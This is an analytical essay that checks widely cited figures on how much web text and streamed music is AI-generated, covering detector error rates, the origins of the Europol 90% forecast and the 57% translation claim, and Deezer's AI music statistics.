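Graphite estimated its detectors' error rates itself. It treated the 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT as human-written and found false positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8%. It also had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.07% and 2% of these on average. Pew gives no miss rate, but Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be false positives. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram made no errors on passages longer than 50 words, though they tested only 20 AI and 20 human samples at each length.

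The table applies the Rogan-Gladen correction for these errors. The last column shows a pessimistic case in which the detector misses a third of AI text, as Pangram did with the rewritten abstracts.

| Estimate | Published share | Corrected for the measured errors | If the detector missed a third of AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphite, new articles | 49.9% | 49.6% | 74% |
| Pew, pages dated after ChatGPT | 35% | 34% | 52% |
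| Dolezal and colleagues, newly archived websites | 35% | 35% | 53% |
| Pew, all pages | 10% | 9% | 14% |

The measured errors affect the estimates much less than the choice of pages does. Even in the pessimistic case, they raise each estimate by no more than half, while switching from Pew's pages to Graphite's multiplies the AI-written share by five.

Graphite's false positive rates may be too high, because its Common Crawl copies date from March 2026 and an article from 2021 could have been rewritten with AI since then. When Pew ran a recent commercial version of Pangram on pages that Common Crawl had saved before ChatGPT, Pangram flagged very few of them. Graphite's 1.8% rate for Pangram may therefore include some AI text. If the detectors never wrongly flagged an article, the corrected share would be 50.5%.

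Undetected rewriting could matter more for Graphite's finding that AI's share has stopped growing. If the true share had risen from 50% to 60%, Graphite would still have measured 50% if its detectors missed about 18% of AI articles. They missed far fewer in Graphite's own test, but that test used unedited articles that AI had written from a summary. Originality.ai missed 18% of the passages in Epoch AI's imitation test, so a miss rate that high is possible if many publishers disguise or rework AI text.

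Detector error matters far more in collections with little AI text. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) flagged 1.85% of the fact-checked social media posts in their 2023 data as machine-generated. They concluded that AI had written or modified at least 1.7%, because at least 93% of flags had been correct in benchmark tests. But about half or more of the texts in those benchmarks were AI-made. If AI had written only 2% of the posts, about 23% of flags would be correct at the error rates from the benchmark that gave the 93%. The 0.93% flagged in 2021, before ChatGPT, is a better guide. Most of those flags were probably false positives, which leaves a rise of about 0.9 points.

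### Why the studies' agreement is weak evidence

All three web studies rely on Pangram. Pew used only Pangram for its main results, as did Dolezal and colleagues, and Graphite used it as one of three detectors. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram, used it for the newspaper study. Dolezal and colleagues paid for the detector with a research grant from Pangram, but they applied for the grant after choosing the detector based on their own tests. If Pangram tends to miss some kinds of AI writing, all of these studies will miss them too.

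Graphite's other two detectors show similar trends, which provides some independent support. But detectors can produce similar totals while labelling individual pages differently. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the first group but only 78.4% of the second.

Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3, and the two agreed on 96%. Most web pages are written by people, though, so two detectors will agree on most pages even if they often disagree about which ones are AI-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two models flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5%, and that the other model confirmed only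 about 63% of those. Pew also chose its 0.2 cutoff to bring Open Pangram's results close to Pangram 3.3's, so it isn't surprising that the totals match.

### Ahrefs' 74%

Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, has published the highest of the well-known figures. The company's *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025) reports that its detector found AI text in 74.2% of 900,000 English-language pages, one per domain, that its crawler first found in April 2025. The figure is accurate as a count of pages with any detected AI text, but the detector classed only 2.5% of pages as "pure AI" and 71.7% as a mixture.

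Law also breaks down the mixed pages by how much of their text the detector attributed to AI: 15.5% had 71% to 99%, and 20.5% had 41% to 70%. He introduces these as shares of the mixed pages, but they may be shares of all pages. Either way, the detector attributed most of the text to AI on between 14% and 39% of all pages, so Ahrefs's headline figure would have been at most 39% under Graphite's definition.

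Counting every page with any trace of AI also produces more false positives. Suppose a detector checks a page passage by passage, wrongly flags 2% of human passages and makes its mistakes independently. On a page of 20 human passages, it has a 33% chance of flagging at least one. Nakajima and Mizuno saw the same effect with 23 detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts. Together, the detectors flagged 11.9% of the abstracts.

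Law doesn't give the detector's false positive rate, or the share of pre-ChatGPT pages it flagged, which could be used to estimate that rate. The rate may have been high. Ahrefs' detector labelled 72% of pages as mixed, while GPTZero labelled 6.4% of Graphite's articles as mixed and Pangram 3.9% of the newspaper articles. The samples differ, but a gap this large probably comes partly from the detector. In the same article, Law announced that Ahrefs was about to launch the detector for its customers. He also cites a survey in which 87% of content marketers said they use AI to create or help create content, but marketers are among the people most likely to use it.

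### Estimating a share without labelling documents

Two groups of academics, Liang and colleagues and Kobak and colleagues, have estimated AI's share of scientific writing from how often certain words appear in a whole collection. Suppose a word appears in a share $h$ of documents that people write, a share $m$ of documents that AI writes and a share $f$ of the whole collection. The word then works like a very bad detector, with a false positive rate of $h$ and a detection rate of $m$, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives AI's share of the collection, $\alpha$:

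$$\alpha = \frac{f-h}{m-h}$$

For example, if "pivotal" appeared in 2% of abstracts before ChatGPT, appears in 12% of AI-written ones and now appears in 4% of all abstracts, then AI wrote (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 20%, of current abstracts. The word is no use for judging a single abstract, since people wrote 40% of the abstracts that contain it. But over thousands of abstracts the estimate can be quite accurate, and it requires no judgment about any particular author.

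Liang and colleagues fit many words at once and measure $m$ on text they generated with an AI model. Nakajima and Mizuno cite Liang and colleagues' estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers contained AI-modified text by September 2024.

Kobak and colleagues compare how often words appear with the frequency expected from earlier years, much as epidemiologists count excess deaths, so they don't need to know $m$. If 20% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a list and 33.5% do, then AI must have affected at least 13.5% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because some AI users avoid the listed words and others would have used them anyway. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the group estimated that AI affected at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, with about 20% in some countries and fields and about 40% in some combinations of the two.

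These methods assume that people's own writing habits stay the same. If scientists pick up "pivotal" from reading AI text, the estimate rises even if the amount of AI-written text does not. The results also depend on which models people use, because different models favor different words. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the more two models' vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on text from one did on text from the other.

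Bestvater and colleagues' word counts for web pages dated after ChatGPT show both the promise of the approach and the problem:

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Words that AI favors, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |

The use of words that AI favors doubled in a year and then stopped rising, while the use of em dashes hardly changed for two years and then nearly doubled. An estimate based only on the words would show AI writing leveling off in 2024, while one based only on em dashes would show it rising sharply in 2025. Newer models may use fewer of the listed words, or people may edit them out now that they are known as signs of AI writing.

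The counts roughly support Pew's 35% without using a detector. If people's word use hadn't changed since early 2023 and AI wrote 35% of the dated pages, AI text would have to use the favored words about 4.4 times as often as people do. Researchers could check this by counting those words in a large sample of AI text. But a web-wide estimate would also need a stable baseline, and the mix of pages in a crawl changes far more from year to year than the format of a biomedical abstract.

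### Opposite headlines for the same result

Graphite published its first study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, in October 2025. It used a single detector, Surfer, with a 4.2% false positive rate, and concluded that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024, although their share had been roughly level since May 2024. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* and Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) both reported this study. Çelebi (2025), in *Graphite*, an article for the site Dataconomy, turned it into a claim that AI generates 52% of all new written content on the internet, which would include emails, forum posts and everything else that Graphite had filtered out.

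Both headlines overstate a result that was close to a tie. When Graphite repeated the study in 2026 with three detectors, its estimates were 3.3 points lower on average. It now puts AI's share at 48% two years after ChatGPT's release, the month when AI had supposedly taken the lead. Graphite attributes the difference to averaging several detectors, but Surfer's higher false positive rate accounts for much of it. Correcting for false positives lowers the first study's late 2023 estimate from 39% to 36.6%, close to the new study's 35.9%.

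The new study also can't show whether AI or humans write more articles. Graphite estimates that AI wrote 50.9% of articles in the last quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. If its articles are spread evenly over time, each quarter has about 3,000, which gives a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. In its title, Graphite describes AI as writing as many articles as humans, and Axios covers the same finding in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

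The size of the first sample is uncertain too. *More articles are now created by AI than humans*, Graphite's article as syndicated by KION, gives it as 65,000 web addresses, while Graphite's website now gives 43,000. Graphite doesn't explain the difference. Both versions include 15,894 articles from before ChatGPT, so the difference is entirely in the later articles, which are the ones that matter for the AI share.

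Pew's figures changed more as they spread. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) used Pew's figure for all pages. TechRadar's *The death of the human web?* led with the 35% figure for pages published since ChatGPT's release, without mentioning that Pew could date only a small minority of pages. Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026) also left out the restriction to pages published since ChatGPT's release, so it overstated the share of all pages more than threefold. It also changed "signs of AI authorship", which includes editing, to "written with AI".

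Pew's essay makes the first of these mistakes easy because it describes the 35% as covering pages published after ChatGPT's release. Pew explains only on the separate methodology page that most pages have no date.

### Articles that people find

Even if AI writes half of new articles, its share of what people read may be much smaller. Graphite found that AI had written only 14% of the articles that rank in Google Search and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cite, according to Axios. If AI and people publish equal numbers of articles, a human article is about six times as likely to rank. Part of that advantage may come from age, because search results include articles published before ChatGPT. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones but hasn't measured it.

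Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content* gives higher figures for search results. According to its detector, which also produced the 74% figure, AI wrote an average of 27% of the text on pages in first place and 31% on pages in tenth. Those are shares of the text on a page, while Graphite's 14% is a share of articles. Ahrefs agrees that AI-heavy pages reach fewer people, finding that pages with low or moderate amounts of AI text appeared to searchers two to three times as often as pages with high amounts.

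## The 90% forecast and the 57% claim

Graphite, Pew and Ahrefs all ran detectors on web pages, though their samples had faults. Two of the most repeated figures about AI content don't come from that kind of measurement. The forecast that up to 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026 seems to go back to a guess about video. The claim that AI produced 57% of online text goes back to a careful count of translated sentences, which Common Crawl had collected more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

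### Europol's footnote

The 90% forecast became famous through *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol writes that, according to experts, "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026".

Because the 90% forecast uses "as much as" and "may", a share of 20% in 2026 would be consistent with it. Europol's definition of synthetic media also covers anything that AI has manipulated, so a holiday photo retouched with AI counts. Europol adds that most synthetic media is made for purposes such as gaming or improving services, so the forecast doesn't mean that 90% of content will be deepfakes.

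Europol's footnote to the number cites only a book, Nina Schick's *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* (2020), and gives no page. A reader could easily assume that the estimate came from the more than 80 law enforcement experts who took part in Europol's workshops. The book appeared two years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have influenced the estimate.

### Schick's versions of the forecast

Schick is a writer and adviser on generative AI. In an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, apparently from the same year as the book, she writes that "some experts" estimate that 90% of all online *video* will be synthetic within five to seven years. She allows that this may be ambitious. She uses the same sentence in an essay for UnHerd. Five to seven years from 2020 is 2025 to 2027, and Europol may have taken its date of 2026 from the middle of that range.

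She has since given several other versions. In a podcast interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she put synthetic media at up to 90% of audiovisual content by the end of the decade. She called this a "punchy stat" but thought the direction was right. According to RightsTech's *CES* (2023), she told a panel at a technology fair that 90% of content may be AI-generated "at least in part" by 2025. That same month, PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) quoted her telling Yahoo Finance that 90% of online content "might" come from AI by 2025, without the qualifier "in part".

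| Version | 90% of what | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schick's article, about 2020 | Video online | 2025 to 2027 |
| Schick, April 2021 | Audiovisual content online | End of the decade |
| Europol, 2022 | Online content | 2026 |
| Schick on the panel, January 2023 | Content, at least partly AI-generated | 2025 |
| Schick to Yahoo Finance, January 2023 | Online content | 2025 |

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave Schick a good reason to bring the date forward, but accounts of what her 2020 book predicted differ. Europol cites the book for a date of 2026. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*, a biography on the US actors' union's website, the book predicted that over 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2030. The marketing consultant Schaefer, interviewing Schick in *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, recalled that one expert in the book had expected the change in three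 to five years, which would be 2023 to 2025.

Schick's reply to an earlier question from Schaefer may explain how "video" became "content". She expected it to become evident within five to seven years that AI wholly or partially generates *all* the content people engage with, but gave no percentage. Europol's sentence seems to combine that broad claim with the 90% figure for video.

The difference matters. Suppose a news site publishes 10 videos and 190 articles a week, and AI makes nine of the videos and none of the articles. AI then makes 90% of the site's video but 4.5% of its content. Measured in megabytes, AI's share of the content would be far higher because video files are so large. None of these versions of the forecast specifies a unit.

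### Who the experts probably were

Schick doesn't name the experts in the ICAEW article, and in the 2021 interview she described them only as people she had been talking to. The most likely candidate is Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive and co-founder of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-generated video.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. In the 2021 interview, Schick mentioned the 90% just after praising Synthesia's work. In October 2025, Riparbelli (2025) wrote in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* that he had predicted five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. That dates his prediction to 2020, the year of Schick's book, and a 2025 deadline fits the three to five years that Schaefer remembered. But the share is 95%, not 90%, and it covers all internet content, not only video. Riparbelli may have misremembered, or made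 more than one prediction. Schick also wrote of "experts" in the plural, so Riparbelli may have been one of several.

If he was the source, Europol's "experts" included the head of a company whose sales depend on the forecast coming true. Schick's SAG-AFTRA biography lists her as an adviser to the same company, Synthesia, and to Truepic, which makes technology for proving that media is authentic. The biography gives no starting dates, so she may have begun advising Synthesia after writing the book. Neither connection makes the forecast wrong, but readers of Europol's report would have had no reason to suspect either one.

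Riparbelli hasn't conceded that his prediction failed. He finds the current share hard to measure and expects it to get close to 95% in the coming years. His company's broad definition of synthetic media would make the forecast easier to meet. Synthesia's *The Future of (Synthetic) Media* (2023) counts a portrait as synthetic if an Instagram filter has added bunny ears to it. By that definition, a very high share of pictures on some photo apps might already qualify, though few people who worry about the 90% forecast are thinking of photo filters.

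### From "may" to 92%

The qualifiers began to disappear soon after Europol published the forecast. Harrison's *Experts* quoted Europol's sentence in full, including "may", but its headline said 90% of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". *Navigating the AI content boom*, from the research firm EMARKETER, kept "could" but credited the forecast to "a study by Europol". O'Reilly's book chapter *The Impact of Synthetic Content* calls the figure a Europol prediction and a "staggering statistic".

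By October 2025, Axios was reporting the 90% figure as Europol's own estimate, leaving out the experts and the words "as much as". The Brussels Times' *Half of new online articles written by AI, research shows* also presented the figure as Europol's estimate of what "will" happen, although it said that AI content didn't seem to be growing that fast.

Two later sources misreport the forecast. *EU predicts AI supremacy online in 2026*, a blog post from late 2025, attributes Europol's forecast to the European Union and calls it "remarkably prescient". Its evidence is Graphite's finding that AI wrote just over half of new English-language articles, which is a smaller share than Europol forecast and covers a much narrower category. In September 2026, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gave Europol's figure as 92% instead of 90% and compared it with a measured 52% of "information on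 the internet", which is Graphite's share of new articles.

Each of these writers had some reason to trust the number, because police agencies have access to evidence that other people lack, and Europol's report describes extensive desk research and expert consultation. But the 90% came from Schick's book, not from that research or consultation. Citing Europol instead of Schick made the forecast look like the result of an investigation.

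At least one fact-checker has challenged the claim that Europol estimated that 90% of online content *will* be AI-generated by 2026. According to CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, Norway's Faktisk rated the claim "not verifiable" in May 2024, in an article whose title calls the estimate outdated. Few people seem to have noticed the correction, since most of the examples above came later.

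Measured shares for 2026 are well below 90%. Graphite put the share at about half of new articles in its sample, and Bestvater and colleagues put it at 10% of all English-language pages. These figures count against the version of the forecast that Europol made famous, at least for text. They don't test the original version, because neither study looked at video and the five to seven years in Schick's article don't end until 2027.

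### What Thompson and colleagues counted

The 57% figure comes from a research paper, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). It studied how cheap machine translation had affected the web text that companies use to train language models. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon.

Thompson and colleagues started with ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl archives. Its makers had converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were close together, so the two sentences in a pair are probably translations of each other. Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs that shared a sentence. If one pair matches an English sentence with a Spanish one, and another matches the same English sentence with a Portuguese one, all three go into one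 group. After removing duplicates, they had 6.38 billion sentences in 90 languages.

| Languages in the group | Groups | Share of groups | Sentences | Share of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,368 million | 62.5% | 2,736 million | 42.9% |
| 3 or 4 | 573 million | 26.2% | 1,895 million | 29.7% |
| 5 to 7 | 177 million | 8.1% | 1,004 million | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 70 million | 3.2% | 745 million | 11.7% |

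The last three rows of sentences add up to 57.1%, which is the share of sentences *in this collection* that exist in three or more languages. The collection excludes sentences without a translation. Counted by groups instead of sentences, the same three rows make up only 37.5%.

The 57.1% isn't a count of machine-made sentences either, because Thompson and colleagues inferred machine translation from quality instead of labeling each sentence as machine or human. They used a scoring program to estimate the quality of a million sentence pairs in each of eight language combinations. The average score fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more, and it fell in every combination. This is good evidence that machines did most of the translating into many languages, since cheap translation is the obvious explanation for poor text appearing in eight languages.

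But each group normally includes the original sentence that the others translate. Assuming every group contains one original, machine translations make up about 44% of the collection if machines made all the translations in groups of three or more languages and none in groups of two. If machines made every translation, the share is about 66%. The 57.1% figure falls between these estimates by coincidence.

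The relevant figure for the web as a whole is the share of sentences that have any translation. Thompson and colleagues compared the collection with the archives it came from and found a translation for 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of French ones. Even if machines had produced every one of those English sentences, the 57% claim would be about six times too high for English. Most of those sentences were probably written in English originally. The researchers looked up 100 short English sentences that existed in many languages, and most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They found no signs that the articles had been translated into English.

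The paper's main finding is that the problem is much worse in languages with little text online. In the ten languages with the least text, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines translated a large fraction of the web text in such languages. They couldn't calculate the fraction of translated sentences for the 36 with the least text, because nobody had published the total number of sentences in those languages.

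The estimates have errors in both directions. Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations, so it may collect too many translated pages. But the method for matching sentences misses more translations in small languages. The archives also end in February 2020, and the web has changed a lot since then.

### How the 57% lost its denominator

The law firm Perkins Coie used both numbers in one paragraph of *Key AI Developments to Watch This Year* (2025). It reported that "one study" found that AI had generated or translated about 57% of all text on the web. In the next sentence, it said Schick predicted that 90% of online content *will* be AI-generated by the end of 2025, though she had told Yahoo Finance only that it "might" be.

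The paragraph doesn't name the study, but the number and the mention of translation point to Thompson and colleagues. They found that 57% of the sentences in a collection of translated sentences were available in three or more languages. The paragraph changes this to a claim that 57% of all text on the web was generated or translated by AI. It opens with the surge in AI content since ChatGPT's release, so readers will take the 57% as a measure of that surge, but every sentence in the study is older than ChatGPT.

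The paper's title probably encouraged this misreading. Someone who reads that a "shocking amount of the web" is machine-translated, and then sees 57.1% in the text, can easily combine the two. Thompson and colleagues did not, and their figure is correct if quoted with the qualification that it covers only translated sentences and the number of languages they exist in. Adding a qualification would not correct the 90% forecast, because it was an opinion from the start.

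A number without a named source is also hard to check. *More than 50% of online content is generated by artificial intelligence*, a May 2026 check by the automated fact-checking site Lenz, reasonably rated that claim false. Two of its 15 sources gave the 57% figure in nearly identical words, both crediting "one widely cited analysis". One of them added that the figure included "generative writing". Lenz listed both as support for the claim and noted that it could not trace the analysis. It also dated Europol's warning to 1 December 2025, which made a forecast from before ChatGPT's release look as if it had been made a month before 2026 began.

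## AI music on Deezer: share of uploads and share of listening

Since January 2025, Deezer, a French music streaming service, has counted AI music as it arrives on the platform. Neither the 90% forecast nor the 57% claim came from a count of this kind. Deezer's software checks the tracks that labels and distributors deliver and flags those made entirely by AI. The company publishes the daily number of flagged tracks and their share of all deliveries. Since June 2025 it has also published their share of plays.

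### From a tenth of uploads to about half

Deezer (2025) first reported about 10,000 AI tracks a day, or 10% of deliveries. It has since added 2026 figures to that page, but Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals* reported the original numbers at the time. The table continues with figures from Deezer's later announcements. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

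| Month | AI share of plays | AI tracks a day | AI share of deliveries | Other tracks a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | not published | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | not published | over 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 0.5% | over 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 1% to 3% | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 1% to 3% | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
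| June 2026 | 1% to 3% | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | unclear |
| October 2026 | 1% to 3% | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | unclear |

The number of non-AI tracks uploaded has stayed near 90,000 a day. The dip in September 2025 is probably due to rounding, since "over 30,000" AI tracks could mean 35,000, which would bring the other tracks back to 90,000. So AI tracks have added to other uploads instead of replacing them.

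Deezer appears to check everything it receives. The January 2026 figures imply about 154,000 deliveries a day, and *Detect AI music*, the sales page for Deezer's detector, gives the number processed as over 150,000 a day. There is therefore no sampling error, and the denominator is clear.

In July 2026, Deezer (2026) announced that AI music had passed half of new uploads for the first time, but this was true only at the June peak. If Deezer was still receiving about 95,000 non-AI tracks a day, the average AI share for June was about 49%.

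Deezer's running total is higher than its daily figures imply. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports more than 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026, including 13.4 million from 2025. Even if 90,000 had arrived every day from 1 January 2026, the total would be about 35 million. Deezer may have found the other 7 million in its older catalog, or by rechecking earlier deliveries with a better detector. If it rechecked earlier deliveries, the early daily figures were too low and the table overstates the growth.

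### How the detector works

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes the detection method that Deezer's researchers developed. Most AI music generators produce a compressed version of a song and then expand it into full sound. The expansion leaves faint, usually inaudible peaks of energy at regularly spaced frequencies. The positions of the peaks depend only on the generator's design, and they stayed the same when researchers trained one design on different music collections.

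The detector averages a track's frequencies over time, subtracts a smooth baseline so that the peaks stand out, and looks for the pattern that AI generators leave between 5 and 16 kHz. The pattern depends on the generator's design, so Deezer can also identify which generator made a track. It says it recognizes Suno, Udio and Riffusion, among others, and can add more when it has examples of their output. It also reports progress in detecting music from generators it has no examples of. Deezer doesn't usually tag music that people made with some help from AI, so its definition is much narrower than the one behind Ahrefs' 74% for web pages.

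The simplest way to fool this kind of detector is to change the track's speed. Playing a song 10% faster moves a peak at 8 kHz to 8.8 kHz, where it doesn't match the pattern the detector uses. Shifting the pitch cut the accuracy of an earlier detector from Deezer's researchers to between 1% and 3%.

Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, solve this by measuring frequency on a logarithmic scale. If the speed changes by a factor $s$, a peak at frequency $f$ moves to $sf$, and

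$$\log(sf) = \log f + \log s$$

Every peak therefore moves the same distance, and the detector can shift its reference pattern to match. This made detection nearly perfect for Suno and Udio tracks at altered speeds. Deezer doesn't mention the improvement in its announcements, so the live detector may not have it.

### Stated errors and an outside test

Deezer estimates that its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At June 2026 upload levels, that would mean about 180 missed tracks and fewer than 10 false alarms a day, which would hardly change the upload share. But Deezer doesn't describe the test behind these rates. It can only measure misses on tracks it knows to be AI-made, so the miss rate can't cover generators it has never come across.

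The best outside evidence comes from Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, who trained the published version of Deezer's method on their own collection of human and AI music and tested it on 10-second clips. The average of its accuracy on human tracks and on AI tracks was 97.6%. It correctly recognized 94.4% of 8,672 human tracks uploaded before 2010, so it wrongly flagged 5.6%. It also missed many tracks from several generators that Liu and colleagues had left out of its training. Altered AI tracks gave it more trouble:

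| Change to the AI track | Share missed |
| --- | --- |
| Loudness adjustment | 5.2% |
| MP3 compression | 12.3% |
| Added noise | 19.6% |
| Pitch or time change | 93.6% |

The detector also missed 36.8% of human tracks that AI had remixed, although Deezer wouldn't usually count those as AI music anyway.

Deezer's live detector must have a lower false positive rate than this version. In 2025 the tracks it flagged received about 0.5% of plays, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.5% of the music people were playing. Its rate could be higher on uploads that hardly anyone plays, but even at 5.6%, the correction formula would lower the AI share of uploads only from 49% to about 46%.

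Missed AI tracks are a bigger concern. If uploaders had changed the pitch or speed of one AI track in ten, and the live detector missed 94% of those, an observed 49% would mean a true share of about 54%. Tracks from unknown generators would raise the true share further. The published share is therefore more likely too low than too high.

### Deezer's interest in the figures

Deezer became a vendor of AI detection after its first year of counting AI-generated uploads. In January 2026, it announced that it was licensing its detector to other companies in the music industry (Deezer, 2026). The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) reported the first deal. Billboard also uses the detector to check its charts.

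Even before then, Deezer had presented figures for its own platform as if they covered all streaming. The title of its April announcement described 18% of all new music uploaded "to streaming" as AI-made (Deezer, 2025), and the title of its September announcement did the same with 28% (Deezer, 2025). Its sales page now applies the 39% from January 2026 to "streaming platforms" in general.

The sales page also claims that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. The figure comes from a survey in which 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one real one and had to classify them (Deezer, 2025). If getting at least one song wrong counted as failing, 87.5% of people would fail by tossing a coin for each song. The survey suggests that those three songs were hard to tell apart, but it doesn't show that 97% of people hear no difference.

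### Out of 1,000 tracks and out of 1,000 plays

Using Deezer's latest figures, for a day when AI tracks make up half of deliveries:

| | Out of 1,000 new tracks | Out of 1,000 plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made entirely by AI | 500 | 10 to 30 |
| AI plays that Deezer judges fraudulent, at 85% | | 8.5 to 25.5 |
| AI plays that remain | | 1.5 to 4.5 |

AI-generated music's share of new tracks on Deezer is 17 to 50 times its share of plays, and more than 100 times its share of the plays that Deezer considers genuine.

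Most of the AI plays are fraudulent because streaming services divide royalties by number of plays. Someone can upload thousands of AI tracks, have bots play them and collect money that would have gone to other artists. Deezer withholds royalties for plays it detects as fraudulent.

The 85% is a maximum, since Deezer found that "up to" that share of AI music plays were fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month. In June of that year, Deezer (2025) put the maximum at 70%. At 70%, genuine plays of AI music would be 3 to 9 in every 1,000 plays on the platform. Deezer (2026) dropped the "up to" in its April summary and left the old 70% figure further down the same page.

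Journalists changed the figure more. Ross (2026), in *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*, reported a share of plays as a share of tracks. The Star reported that Deezer had removed up to 85% of the *fraudulent* AI streams, which would mean that at least 15% of the known fraud was still earning royalties.

Most streaming fraud on Deezer doesn't involve tracks it flags as AI. In 2025, 80 of every 1,000 streams (8%) were fraudulent, and at most about 26 of those 80 were plays of AI tracks. The overall fraud rate has changed little since 2022, before the surge in AI uploads, when Deezer (2023) put it at about 7%.

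AI's share of plays may be growing, but Deezer's figures are too vague to show how fast. The share went from about 0.5% in November 2025 to "between 1% and 3%" two months later, while daily AI uploads rose by only a fifth. It has stayed in that range since, although uploads grew by half, but it could have tripled without leaving the range.

### Why so few people play the tracks

Deezer attributes the low share of plays to its policy of keeping flagged tracks out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. This must explain some of the gap between uploads and plays, so a service that recommended AI tracks freely might see a higher share of plays. But Deezer also reports that most AI tracks are never played, and many uploaders don't need human listeners because bots can play their tracks.

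The upload share also covers only newly delivered tracks, while plays are spread over a catalogue that includes decades of older music. If 20% of plays go to tracks delivered since January 2025, and those tracks include nearly all the AI music, AI's share of those plays would be 5% to 15%, still far below its share of uploads but much closer to it. Deezer could settle this by publishing AI's share of plays of recent tracks.

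Apple Music has reported a similar gap between uploads and listening. Oliver Schusser, the Apple vice president who runs the service, said in April 2026 that AI-generated music made up more than a third of the tracks delivered to it but less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. Apple uses its own detection technology, so this is a fairly independent check on Deezer, which reported that month that 44% of its uploads were AI-generated. The upload shares are probably similar because distributors usually send the same tracks to many services.

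The two companies' fraud figures differ much more. Apple says less than 0.5% of streams are manipulated, according to 9to5Mac, while Deezer says 8%. Fraudsters may prefer Deezer, but the companies may also define or detect fraud differently, which makes the 85% figure harder to interpret.

Figures from both services are limited evidence about streaming as a whole. Spotify has over 30% of the global market, according to The Ankler, and has announced that it will label AI artists. If it also published AI's share of its uploads and plays, those figures would cover far more listeners. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports no sustained rise in listening across the industry to match the uploads.

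### Sharing a playlist with one AI track

Another of Deezer's measures makes exposure look much higher. In June 2026, Deezer (2026) reported that 43% of people switching from other services already had AI tracks in their playlists. By October, it reported 57% of more than 53,000 new users (Deezer, 2026).

This figure is compatible with a tiny share of plays, because it counts anyone with at least one AI track. Suppose each person has saved 500 tracks and AI made 1 in every 600 saved tracks, spread at random. The chance of having at least one is

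$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{600}\right)^{500} \approx 57\%$$

One in 600 is about 1.7 in 1,000, which is within the range for genuine AI plays in the table above. False positives would add a little. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about 5% of people with 500 human-made tracks would have at least one wrongly flagged.

Deezer contrasts the 57% with a survey in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no AI music in their playlists. The two figures don't show how many people were wrong, because the survey covered the public in eight countries and the 57% covers people who had just joined Deezer. TechRadar's *Every label in the world is delivering AI* made a similar mistake when it reported Apple's figure of 0.5% of listening as 0.5% of users. If everyone played one AI track in every 200, AI music would make up 0.5% of listening but reach 100% of users.

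### Which share to use

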